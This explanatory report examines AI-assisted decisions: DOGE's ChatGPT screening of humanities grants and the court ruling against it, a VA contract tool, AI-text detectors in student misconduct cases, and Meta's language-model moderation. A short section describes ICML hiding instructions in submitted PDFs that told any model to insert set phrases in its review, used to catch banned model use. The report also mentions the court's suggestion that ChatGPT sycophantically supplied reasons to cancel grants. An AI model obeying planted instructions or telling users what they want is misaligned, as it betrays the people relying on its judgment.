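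| A history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite building and waste codes | The industry influenced municipal officials to favor plastics |
| Imaging and reconstruction of damaged manuscripts of ancient writings attributed to Moses | The project gives insight into Jewish thought |
| Restoration of the oldest surviving Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York | The work celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
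| Digitizing radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI |
| A medical humanities minor at Georgetown University | The course would enhance the well-being of pre-health students |

Several of these rationales rest on phrases about access, heritage or inclusion that grant writers put into almost any description. The plastics rationale lacks even such a phrase, and it broke the rules Fox had set. According to ACLS, he had told ChatGPT not to use the phrase "this description", but the reply used it and exceeded his length limit, at nearly 180 characters. A few lines of code could have caught both faults and sent the grant to a person.

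It is harder to say how many of the answers were wrong, because that depends on what DEI means. ChatGPT flagged a project to digitize African-American newspapers from California. McDonald testified that the project didn't involve DEI, but many people would say it did. Fox defended the model's yes for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust, calling the film "inherently related to DEI" because it was about marginalized women's voices. Two officials in the same process used the term differently, so nobody can calculate the screen's false positive rate without first choosing a definition.

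Consistency is easier to check. Rogelberg reports that 11 of the descriptions concerned new heating and cooling equipment, and that ChatGPT flagged two of them as DEI. The reason it gave for one of them, a grant for the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, was "addressing environmental sustainability in cultural heritage preservation", which isn't DEI under any common definition. Differences in wording may explain why it flagged only those two, or the model may have answered differently by chance. The spreadsheet has only one answer per grant, so it can't show which explanation is right.

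### How many grants did ChatGPT flag?

Press accounts disagree. Rogelberg gives 1,163 descriptions, 1,057 flagged and 42 kept, which would mean that ChatGPT flagged 91%. Other outlets say 97%.

The exhibits explain most of the difference. ACLS counts 1,162 descriptions, and McMahon cites the spreadsheet's rows 2 to 1163, which is the same number. Fortune's number probably comes from the label on the last row and so includes the header. The 97% matches the cancellation rate for the whole exercise, in which DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared only about 40 that the Biden administration had awarded. That rate includes grants that staff had flagged and grants that DOGE cancelled for other reasons, so outlets that give it as ChatGPT's flagging rate have most likely confused the two.

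McMahon takes the figure of 1,057 from a list of terminated grants and uses it for those that DOGE identified as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone. The number of times ChatGPT answered yes could be slightly different.

On these figures, ChatGPT answered no about 105 times. Only about 40 grants survived, so a no often didn't save the grant. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they were targeting any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. The grants they kept were largely archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

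A screen that flags 91% of grants gives an official little information under any definition of DEI. The number of correct flags can't exceed the number of grants that concern DEI. If half of the 1,162 grants did, at most 55% of the flags could be right, and if a tenth did, at most 11%. The agency's staff, who knew the grants better, had already rated these not applicable.

### What the court decided

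McMahon ruled on May 7, 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment, because NEH grants pay for private people's speech and the government may not withdraw such a benefit because of the viewpoint expressed. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The court held that DOGE had classified grants by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics without a rational connection to any legitimate government interest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Finally, DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, since Congress gave the power over them to the NEH's chair and DOGE's role was supposed to be advisory.

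The government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, and Fox had called the model's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers wholesale. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had let continue after reading the model's rationale and disagreeing with it. McMahon held that the classifications "are the Government's own for constitutional purposes" (quoted in Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*).

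Ascher also points out that the spreadsheet helped the plaintiffs. Courts rarely get written proof of a discriminatory motive, but this spreadsheet had a column of it. For example, a film about the Colfax Massacre was marked "yes" because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights".

None of the three grounds depends on whether ChatGPT was accurate. McMahon says many of the classifications were incoherent, but that what mattered was that DOGE had set out to eliminate grants over disfavored ideas. The plaintiffs also made a claim more directly about the quality of the process, that cancelling grants en masse without considering each one was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. McMahon left it undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that the court could hear it. So the ruling doesn't settle whether an agency could use a language model in this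 way for a lawful purpose.

McMahon also writes in the opinion that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them to satisfy the demand. The court did not establish this, though some reports of the case could leave that impression. McMahon inferred it from how poor the rationales were, whereas the findings about the prompt, the missing definition and the unread applications come from documents and testimony.

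The guess is reasonable, given how well researchers have documented sycophancy. But the words "at all" in the prompt could explain many of the yeses without sycophancy, and a model that was only being sycophantic would presumably have flagged all 11 heating systems. If Fox submitted each description in a new conversation, ChatGPT couldn't have inferred anything from the repeated requests, because it would have seen only one. Someone could test the guess by running the same descriptions through the same model with a definition of DEI and a neutral question.

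The public learned about ChatGPT's role only because the court forced the government to disclose it. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none about keyword searches or AI. After the court ordered more, the government handed over about 3,700. That record may also be incomplete. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the plaintiffs' complaint that McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had discussed official business on the messaging app Signal without preserving the messages. McDonald testified that he had set his messages to delete automatically after a few days.

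McMahon ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, on July 6, 2026, and the docket showed no decision by late August. ACLS says the plaintiffs have also appealed there over the closure of NEH offices and programs. On August 5, McMahon told the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers win fees from it. Grantees have faced uncertainty for over a year. The High Point Museum, which had already started work on its heating system, told Fortune that it had recovered about 70% of its grant through the termination clause.

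### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

DOGE also used language models to review contracts. In 2025, DOGE software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a program that marked contracts as "munchable" at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for former soldiers. According to The Independent, the term meant that VA staff could do the work instead of a contractor. Lavingia had no background in government or health care. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the program and had experts review its prompts.

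The program first had an OpenAI model extract basic information about a contract, then had it judge whether the contract was "munchable." Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document. Government contracts tend to begin with summary information, so the model often had to judge a service without a description of it.

Lavingia's prompt was much more detailed than Fox's. It asked for descriptions of the contractor, what it supplied and who benefited, and it listed some exceptions, such as medical record systems that directly support patient care. But it didn't define important terms such as "core medical/benefits" or DEI, even though it told the model to cut DEI programs. It also didn't specify what made a consultant necessary or which contracts federal law requires. ProPublica reports that the program marked a core part of the VA's contract procurement system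 as munchable.

The model also contributed to the errors. Lavingia had to use older OpenAI models available through the VA, which experts told ProPublica couldn't handle complex tasks. A newer model would probably have made fewer mistakes extracting facts, but it would still have had to guess what "core" meant and what the rest of the contract contained.

Lavingia acknowledged errors but said VA staff had corrected them later, and that nobody ended a contract "without human review". He said his part was to hand VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top. It's difficult to know how effective the review was. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't even see who made the final decisions. Staff who wanted to keep a contract had to justify it in 255 characters or fewer, about twice the space Fox gave ChatGPT, under a rule that was older than the program. One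 recalled having only a few hours to do it.

The VA case also lacks a record like the one the NEH lawsuit produced, so the effects of the program's errors can't be traced. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the program flagged over 2,000 contracts. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had disclosed, and ProPublica reports that they found significant errors in the agency's lists. Without a reliable list, nobody outside the VA can tell how many of the cancelled contracts the program had flagged, or whether the agency would have cancelled them anyway. One contract that the program flagged and the VA later ended was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device.

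## How reliable is AI-detection evidence against students?

The DOGE staffers asked ChatGPT what a text was about, whereas many universities that suspect cheating use an AI-text detector to find out who wrote a student's essay. The lecturer sees a percentage, often from Turnitin, next to the essay. That percentage may be the first evidence against the student, and sometimes it is the only evidence.

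### What the percentage means

To calculate perplexity, which the simplest detectors rely on, the program runs the text through a language model and records the probability that the model gave each word before seeing it. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives the words of a four-word sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, their product is 1/64. The sentence's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely words each time. A perplexity-based detector labels a text as machine-written if its perplexity is below a cut-off. Early detectors labeled the US Constitution as AI-written, probably because it appears so often in models' training data that they predict it easily.

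Newer commercial detectors are mostly classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Pangram's developers, for instance, pair each human text with a machine-written one of similar length on the same subject, so that the classifier can't rely on topic alone. They then run it on a large collection of human writing and retrain it with the texts it wrongly marked as AI. This trains the classifier specifically to avoid false accusations, which isn't possible with a perplexity cut-off.

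Turnitin splits an essay into overlapping passages of a few hundred words, scores the sentences, and reports how much of the text it attributes to a machine. A score of 84% therefore refers to the share of the text, not the probability that the student cheated. Even a score of 100% doesn't express certainty, because the software may have classified every sentence as machine-written by only a narrow margin.

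### Asking ChatGPT whether it wrote the essay

In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce told a class, including students about to graduate, that he had pasted their last three essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He tested each essay twice and gave a zero if the answer was yes both times. The university held back some diplomas while it investigated. Several students cleared themselves, at least one with Google Docs timestamps, and another student admitted using ChatGPT in the course. The university said that nobody failed or missed graduation because of the episode.

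ChatGPT can't determine whether it wrote an essay, because it can't search what it has written for other people. When somebody asks, it generates a plausible reply, as it would to any question. Testing each essay twice doesn't help much, because a model that tends to answer yes will probably do so again.

The lawyer Antony Haynes later ran a similar test on seven 500-word excerpts of his own pre-pandemic writing. According to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, ChatGPT estimated at least a 30% chance that AI had written each excerpt, and a 60% to 80% chance for one of them. Even at the low end, these estimates imply that AI wrote two or three of the seven, when it wrote none.

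### How often detectors accuse the wrong person

Turnitin claims a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents, counting only those in which it attributes more than a fifth of the text to AI. It has said that it keeps this rate low by accepting that it will miss about 15% of machine-written text. It reports a false positive rate of about 4% for single sentences.

Turnitin explained its 4% figure as the chance that a sentence its software highlights is really human-written. That is the share of highlights that are wrong, and it depends on how much machine-written text was in Turnitin's test. It doesn't measure how often the software highlights a sentence by an honest student. People often misread the figure. Grundy, in *The Unfairness of AI-Flagged Academic Misconduct Investigations in UK Universities*, takes it to mean that the software could mislabel a sizeable fraction of human work.

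Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false flags at the scale of a university. Vanderbilt University, which switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, calculated that at that rate the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022.

Independent tests of Turnitin have been small. Grundy cites one by Temple University in which the detector identified 77% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 7% of human ones. That 7% is two of 30 texts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to over 20%. The test gives some reason to doubt Turnitin's claim but is too small to settle the matter.

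The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues at Stanford. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors marked 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written but classified the American essays almost perfectly. This is probably because the non-native writers used a narrower vocabulary, which lowers perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to about 12%, so using AI made these essays less likely to be flagged.

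In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem uses Stanford's 61% figure to argue that British universities should suspend detection as a primary source of evidence. But the seven detectors didn't include Turnitin's, which is used in most of the British cases. Turnitin later tested its own software on longer texts and reported practically no difference between native and non-native writers. A vendor's test of its own product doesn't settle the question, but the 61% figure doesn't show how often Turnitin misjudges these students.

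Some newer detectors very rarely mistake human writing for AI writing, as the study of admissions essays from before ChatGPT found. In 2025, University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open-source detector on nearly 2,000 human passages and machine-written counterparts. Pangram's error rates were close to zero in both directions, even on passages of under 50 words. Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate under 0.5% without missing much more AI text. The passages came from sources such as news articles, reviews and résumés, not student essays, though the admissions essays partly fill that gap.

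Some detectors now work, but they vary so much that a panel can't use Pangram's error rate to defend a flag from another product. To judge how reliable a flag is, the panel would need to know the product, the version, the cut-off and whether anyone had tested the detector on writing like the student's, though many students only ever learn the percentage score.

### Paraphrased and lightly edited text

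Detectors catch less AI text when someone has altered it. Aformeziem cites an evaluation with 805 samples in which mostly older tools identified only 39.5% of unaltered AI text on average, and simple changes to the text roughly halved that. In Temple's test, Turnitin spotted 63% of paraphrased AI texts and 43% of texts that were part human and part machine. Pangram did better in the Chicago study, where it still caught nearly all the text run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to get past detectors.

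Detectors most easily catch students who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged, and they may miss students who cheat more carefully. If a detector also has a high false positive rate, the students it flags will include both careless cheats and honest students who write in a predictable style.

A student may write an essay and then have Grammarly or a chatbot polish the sentences. A detector that marks the result as AI may be right about the final wording, even though the student did the thinking and the rules may have allowed the polishing. More accurate software doesn't solve this problem, because it still only assesses the wording.

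### Six thousand cases at one university

Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, describes how this affected students. A final-year nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she applied for graduate jobs. She believes this cost her a position. A Turnitin report attributed 84% of a student paramedic's essay to AI. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting.

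The university told the ABC that the figures were "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But the ABC's documents indicate that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. Staff also asked students for their notes and internet search histories to show that they hadn't used AI, which in practice made students prove their innocence. The university says it no longer does this.

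ACU's figures are hard to reconcile. The university also said that about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 didn't, so at most about 600 confirmed breaches could have been unrelated to AI, and the total could be at most about 1,200. Yet dismissing a quarter of the referrals would leave 4,500. Either the internal count was wrong, as the university maintains, or thousands of referrals ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach. The dismissal rate also isn't the detector's false positive rate, because it leaves out the honest essays that the software passed, and some of the dismissed students may have cheated.

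ACU dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025, having known of problems with it for more than a year. According to Aformeziem, UCLA and the University of California San Diego also dropped it in 2024, followed by the University of Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin University in January 2026. Other universities kept a detector but don't treat its result as decisive. The University at Buffalo, where a student cleared herself after Turnitin flagged three of her assignments, told the ABA Journal that instructors must have additional evidence. Turnitin also advises against using its score as the sole basis for acting against a student.

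Requiring more evidence helps only if staff look at it with an open mind. Grundy argues that once investigators have seen "85% AI-generated", they tend to look for confirmation, and may treat a well-written paragraph as suspicious. Grundy proposes that markers write down any concerns before they see the report. Grundy also thinks universities shouldn't open a formal investigation on a flag alone, which seems right for a detector that wrongly flags one honest essay in 14. If a detector wrongly flags one in several hundred, a flag seems a fair reason to ask for a student's drafts.

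### What decided the cases that reached court

| Case | Role of a detector | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelphi University, New York, January 2026 | Turnitin score of 100% | The professor's own email and an unfair procedure | Court annulled the finding |
| University of Minnesota, February 2026 | A score was in the file, but the panel didn't rely on it | Graders' judgment, irrelevant sources, inconsistent testimony | Court upheld the expulsion |
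| Tatarstan, Russia, 2026 | The main evidence | Nobody competent had checked the report | Court reinstated the student |
| Dubai, October 2026 | The student disputed it | Invented references and court rulings | Court upheld the dismissal |
| Groningen, Netherlands, 2026 | None reported | The judge found the supposedly invented sources | Court cleared the student |
| Rotterdam, Netherlands, 2026 | None reported | An AI-made bibliography that the student hadn't properly declared | Student lost |
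| Maastricht, Netherlands, 2026 | None reported | Errors in references that her notes didn't explain | Student lost |

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University, got a zero on a history essay and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. Accounts of the penalty differ, but Marber's (2026) ruling in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* shows that the university didn't expel him. The confusion may have started because a second offense could have meant expulsion, as CBS News reports in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

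The professor had recommended only a three-hour course. When Adelphi declared Newby responsible, the professor emailed him that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and that its system seemed to find students responsible unless they contested the claim. He advised Newby to object. Marber held that this email undermined the charge and left the finding without a valid basis. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser, and the official who issued the finding decided the appeal.

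Marber didn't decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate or whether Newby used AI, although CBS News says the court found that Newby didn't. Marber did fault the university for not considering reports from two other detectors, run by Newby's parents, that gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. But nobody established how accurate those detectors were either. The conflicting results show that at least one detector was wrong, but not which one.

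Detector results are no stronger as evidence when students use them against staff. In one case the OIA published in July 2025, an MBA student ran dissertation feedback through a detector and complained that AI had written part of it. The university said that markers had used a standard template, and the OIA did not uphold the complaint.

In the Tatarstan case, the courts ruled more directly on a detector report. A linguistics student submitted a thesis, and her supervisor reported a small amount of generated text on a few pages, without giving a percentage. She corrected the thesis, but the university rejected the new version as late and expelled her. She argued that the reports had classed some passages as both AI-written and human-written, and the university couldn't explain why. The republic's Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the expulsion was unlawful, according to RAPSI's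 *Суд признал незаконным отчисление студентки из-за подозрений в использовании ИИ* (2026). The court reasoned that a probabilistic report that no qualified person had properly checked could not be the sole and indisputable proof of dishonesty.

In a University of Minnesota case, the panel had more evidence. Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour exam in 2024 that banned AI. Graders thought his answers didn't match his earlier writing and included ideas the class hadn't covered. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) reports that they also compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing. Yang denied using AI and, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*, alleged that a professor had altered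 the ChatGPT answer used for comparison. The university expelled him, and he lost his student immigration status as a result.

A match with a ChatGPT answer is more useful than a score, because the student can read both texts and argue about the resemblance. How much the match proves depends on how often honest answers to the same question also resemble ChatGPT's, and how many ChatGPT answers the graders generated before finding a close one. Yang's advocate tried to generate new answers during the hearing, but the chair stopped this because the panel "does not create new evidence". That might have been reasonable at that point, but somebody should have run the comparison properly beforehand, using several ChatGPT answers and other students' exams.

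A federal judge dismissed Yang's suit in October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the university's decision in February 2026. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the appeals court found substantial evidence for the panel's conclusion. The court didn't decide for itself whether Yang had cheated, and the panel only had to find that he more likely than not had done so. The ruling therefore doesn't show that graders can recognize AI writing.

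In another dispute over writing style, a student sued the University of Michigan in February 2026, saying it had mistaken disability-related traits in her writing for signs of AI use. Reason reports that the judge has so far decided only that she can't sue anonymously.

### Invented references

Fake references, which anyone can check, helped persuade a court in Dubai. A master's student in dispute resolution law argued that AI-detection software was unreliable, but a court-appointed expert had also found the fake references and citations to nonexistent court rulings. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that the Court of Cassation thought doubts about detectors didn't invalidate this other evidence.

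Dutch judges have looked more closely at how the errors arose. The Council of State, the country's highest court for education disputes, decided three such cases in summer 2026 and required proof beyond reasonable doubt, a stricter standard than in England or the United States. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes the cases.

A marketing student at Groningen said that ChatGPT had introduced the errors in his bibliography when he asked it to reorganize the list, and he produced an earlier version without them. The exam board still found fraud, because the main text cited three sources that were missing from the bibliography, and the board believed these were invented too. The judge searched online and found a suitable source for each citation, by the named author and from the right year. The judge treated the errors as carelessness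 and said that the right response to carelessness is a lower mark.

The Rotterdam student had used ChatGPT to compile her bibliographies from scratch. She said the main text was accurate, but the court held that a bibliography is a full part of the work. Her program allowed AI only with a declaration listing the prompts, and she had submitted none for one assignment and an incomplete one for another. Her case depended on the declaration and on what she had used ChatGPT for, so nobody had to guess who wrote the prose.

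The third student, at Maastricht, denied using AI. She blamed wrong years, titles and page numbers on a poor internet connection, incomplete notes and memory. She also had dyslexia. She handed over her notes, but the judge couldn't find the errors in them. There was no conclusive proof, yet the judge decided that fraud was the best explanation. That is hard to reconcile with a standard of beyond reasonable doubt, since the best explanation can still leave considerable doubt.

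False references also don't prove that a chatbot wrote the rest of an essay, since the student may have used one only for the bibliography. Looking for false references also won't identify students who used a chatbot but checked the references it gave them.

### Drafts and oral examinations

Drafts and version histories can clear a student. The ABA Journal describes a law student who had eight weeks of documentation and instructor feedback for a brief, and whose school later dismissed the whole case. Drafts can also count against a student, as the Maastricht notes did. But a missing draft proves little, since plenty of people write in one file and overwrite it. Having drafts isn't conclusive either, since a cheating student can ask a chatbot for an outline and rough notes as well as the essay.

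Oral examinations, or vivas, test whether students understand what they submitted. The OIA advises universities to allow for the time since the student did the work, and to ask how they prepared it as well as what they know. In 2025 the OIA upheld a complaint against a university that had done neither properly. Turnitin had flagged an international student's coursework, and the university found misconduct because the student showed poor understanding in a viva. The student said that too much time had passed, and that they had used Grammarly believing the rules allowed it. The university hadn't shared its evidence beforehand, and the examiners never asked how the student had worked on the assignment.

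A university's account of a viva can also be wrong. In another case, a university said a student had admitted to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had only said they used Google to look up synonyms. The university had also ignored its own rule about asking for drafts, and hadn't considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native writers. The OIA told it to reconsider the AI allegation, but accepted a separate finding that the student had colluded with another person.

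Speaking ability is a particularly weak guide to whether a student wrote a text. In a 2026 appeal at Maastricht University, the exam board argued that a student's written English was far better than her spoken English. Its stronger point was that she couldn't explain the core concepts in her own text. Many people write a second language much better than they speak it, especially when accused of misconduct, but they can usually explain their own argument in simpler words.

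The clearest evidence is an admission. One student told examiners in a viva that they had used AI in their dissertation. They hadn't declared this, although the rules required it. The university gave a mark of zero. The student complained that they got no credit for honesty, but the OIA found the university's decision reasonable. The university had also considered draft notes and written responses, and had made sure that the student knew the rules. Students who hear about the case may conclude that they gain nothing by admitting AI use.

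Detectors played a part in four of the five July 2025 cases in which a university accused a student. In all four, the university reconsidered or the OIA told it to. The OIA chooses which cases to publish, so these outcomes don't show how often complaints succeed. Each time, the OIA objected to how the university had handled the evidence, such as by not sharing documents or not giving reasons, and it never ruled that the detector had been wrong.

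### Planted instructions

Someone who controls a document can detect language-model use by hiding instructions in it, rather than by judging writing style. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did this to its reviewers in 2026. It had assigned some of them to a policy that banned language models, and it hid an instruction in each submitted PDF that told any model reading the file to include two particular phrases in its review. ICML chose the phrases at random from a large list, so a human reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. It found hundreds of reviews that broke the ban and rejected nearly 500 papers by the reviewers responsible.

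If a review contains two arbitrary phrases that a hidden instruction told language models to include, that is much stronger evidence of model use than a detector score. A reviewer's habits or first language don't make them more likely to write those phrases, and the organizers can calculate the chance of a coincidence in advance. The trap misses reviewers who notice the instruction or delete the phrases, so a reviewer who passes it may still have used a model.

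Lecturers can hide instructions in essay questions in the same way, but they have to interpret the result more carefully. A blind student's screen reader may read the hidden text aloud, and the student may follow it as part of the assignment. Even if the phrase came from a model, it shows only that the student gave the model the question, perhaps to have it translated or explained. That was enough for reviewers under a complete ban, but in a course that allows some uses of AI, the lecturer would still have to find out what the student did with the model's answer.

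## What happens when platforms let models remove posts and accounts?

A university can spend weeks on one suspicious essay, but Meta can't hold a hearing about each of the hundreds of billions of items people post on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. On most large platforms, software makes the first decision about a post, and the user finds out afterwards. Meta is now giving much of this work to language models.

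### From a written policy to a removed post

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at the music service Spotify, describes how platforms have enforced their rules by machine. Early tools looked for banned words or exact copies of known images, and users could get around them with small alterations. Trained classifiers cope better with variation, but when the policy changes, the labeled posts they learned from no longer match it, and relabeling them is often impractical.

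A platform can put its policy directly in a language model's prompt, followed by the post to be judged. A rule against selling drugs might come with examples such as an advert for pills without a prescription (not allowed) and a news story about drug prices (allowed).

Editing a prompt is much faster than relabeling posts, but one unclear sentence in a prompt can affect every verdict. Mistakes in a classifier's training labels, by contrast, partly cancel out across thousands of labels. Palla and colleagues also note that models can respond differently to the same policy when it is written as bullet points instead of paragraphs. To find out whether the model applies the policy as intended, the platform has to compare the model's verdicts with those of people who know the policy well.

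Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that the company that developed the model has usually given it other instructions, which take priority over the platform's policy. They also worry that on forums where volunteers write and enforce the rules, the volunteers might reword a rule until the model can apply it, or keep the prompt secret so that people can't evade the rule. Members would then not know the rule in force. The researchers don't measure how often this happens.

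The platform must also decide what to do with each verdict. A classifier scores each post, so a platform might remove those above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a person, and leave the rest. Lowering the removal cut-off catches more violations but also removes more harmless posts. A language model often returns only a label, so the platform has no cut-off to adjust unless it also asks for a confidence score.

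Many platforms count each violation as a strike against the account and ban it after a set number, though they may ban it immediately for the most serious violations. Strike limits can turn a low error rate into a serious risk for people who post a lot. Suppose a platform wrongly removes one in 1,000 harmless posts and bans an account after five strikes in a year. Someone who posts 100 times a year has almost no chance of a wrongful ban. A business that posts 3,000 times can expect three wrongful strikes, and has nearly a one in five chance of at least five, if the errors are independent and nobody reverses them.

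### Meta's move to language models

The American public radio station WYSU (2025) carried a report in May that Meta was seeing language models outperform people "for select policy areas". By December, the models had beaten both Meta's reviewers and its existing software at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

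Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" wherever they consistently did better than its current methods, and would rely less on outside companies to review content. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are based on language models. Meta said the systems would cover languages spoken by 98% of people online; it had previously covered about 80 languages.

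Meta also said that people would still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as those on reports to law enforcement and appeals of disabled accounts. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on those appeals. Meta's examples don't include the original decision to disable an account, so a user might have to appeal before any person looks at the case.

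The change happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. The Financial Times later reported that language models had taken over about half of the cases that Meta would previously have sent to a human reviewer. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes the report, says Meta wanted models to handle nine in ten such cases for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the change to 2025, but that is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement in March 2026 that it was only beginning to deploy these systems.

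The Financial Times's sources said the main purpose was to save billions of dollars, which Meta denied. Employees complained that the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta wasn't measuring the models' performance well enough, which it also denied. Meta told staff to switch moderation from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so it would need to repeat any tests it had done on Gemini.

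### What Meta's error figures measure

| Meta's figure | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60% fewer mistakes, twice as many violations caught | An early test on adult sexual solicitation, compared with review teams | The number of cases and the error rates themselves |
| 13% fewer mistakes, 10% more violations caught | An average from later internal tests, compared with human staff | The error rates, the results by policy and language, and what counts as a mistake |
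| About 91% precision on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | The share of content Meta acted on that really broke its rules, at the end of the first half of 2026 | How much of the error came from language models |

The 60% and 13% figures are compatible because the first covers only one kind of content. Neither shows how often the models are wrong. If human reviewers were wrong in 10% of cases, 13% fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7%, and if they were wrong in 2%, it would be about 1.7%.

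It also isn't clear whether "mistakes" includes missed violations. If it does, both parts of Meta's later claim could be true even if the models remove more harmless posts than people do. Suppose reviewers face 1,000 posts that break the rules. They catch 700, miss 300 and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts, making 400 mistakes in total. A model that catches 10% more violations catches 770 and misses 230. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, it makes 348, and 118 of those must be wrongful removals. Meta may well mean only wrongful removals, which would resolve the problem, but it would need to publish the two kinds of error separately to show that.

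Meta uses "precision" to mean positive predictive value, the share of the content it acted on that had broken its rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff review a sample of this content, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. The latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), mean that roughly one removal in 12 was a mistake. In the third quarter of 2025, when the rate was about one in ten, Meta pointed out that wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted, though 0.1% of 100 billion posts would be 100 million.

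These figures are global averages, so the record could be much worse in one language or on one policy. Precision is also measured per piece of content, so it is a poor measure of how often Meta wrongly disables whole accounts. To judge a model's removals for alleged fraud, for example, an outsider would need both the precision and the false positive rate for that policy.

Some evidence suggests that the language models catch more. Meta credits them with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said that the next reports would reflect its use of AI to measure violating content, so a change in measurement might explain part of the drop.

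In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and the other co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, say they think the change could bring benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less disturbing work for reviewers. They also urge Meta to publish its test results, to show how the models perform across different cultures and in conflict zones.

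### Independent tests on hate speech

Outside researchers have tested similar models on public posts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had trained native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages under Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. The tweets are a representative sample of a single day on the platform in September 2022, whereas many tests use collections with a much higher share of hate speech than normal.

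Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. At that rate, if a system caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, only about 12% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful.

The researchers tested several classifiers and GPT-5.1, a leading language model at the time. They gave GPT-5.1 no worked examples. At every cut-off, the classifiers either missed much of the hate speech or removed many other tweets. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate speech, but only a small share of the tweets it flagged were hate speech. Performance was particularly poor in languages from outside Europe, and worse in English than in several other European languages, although English has the most training data.

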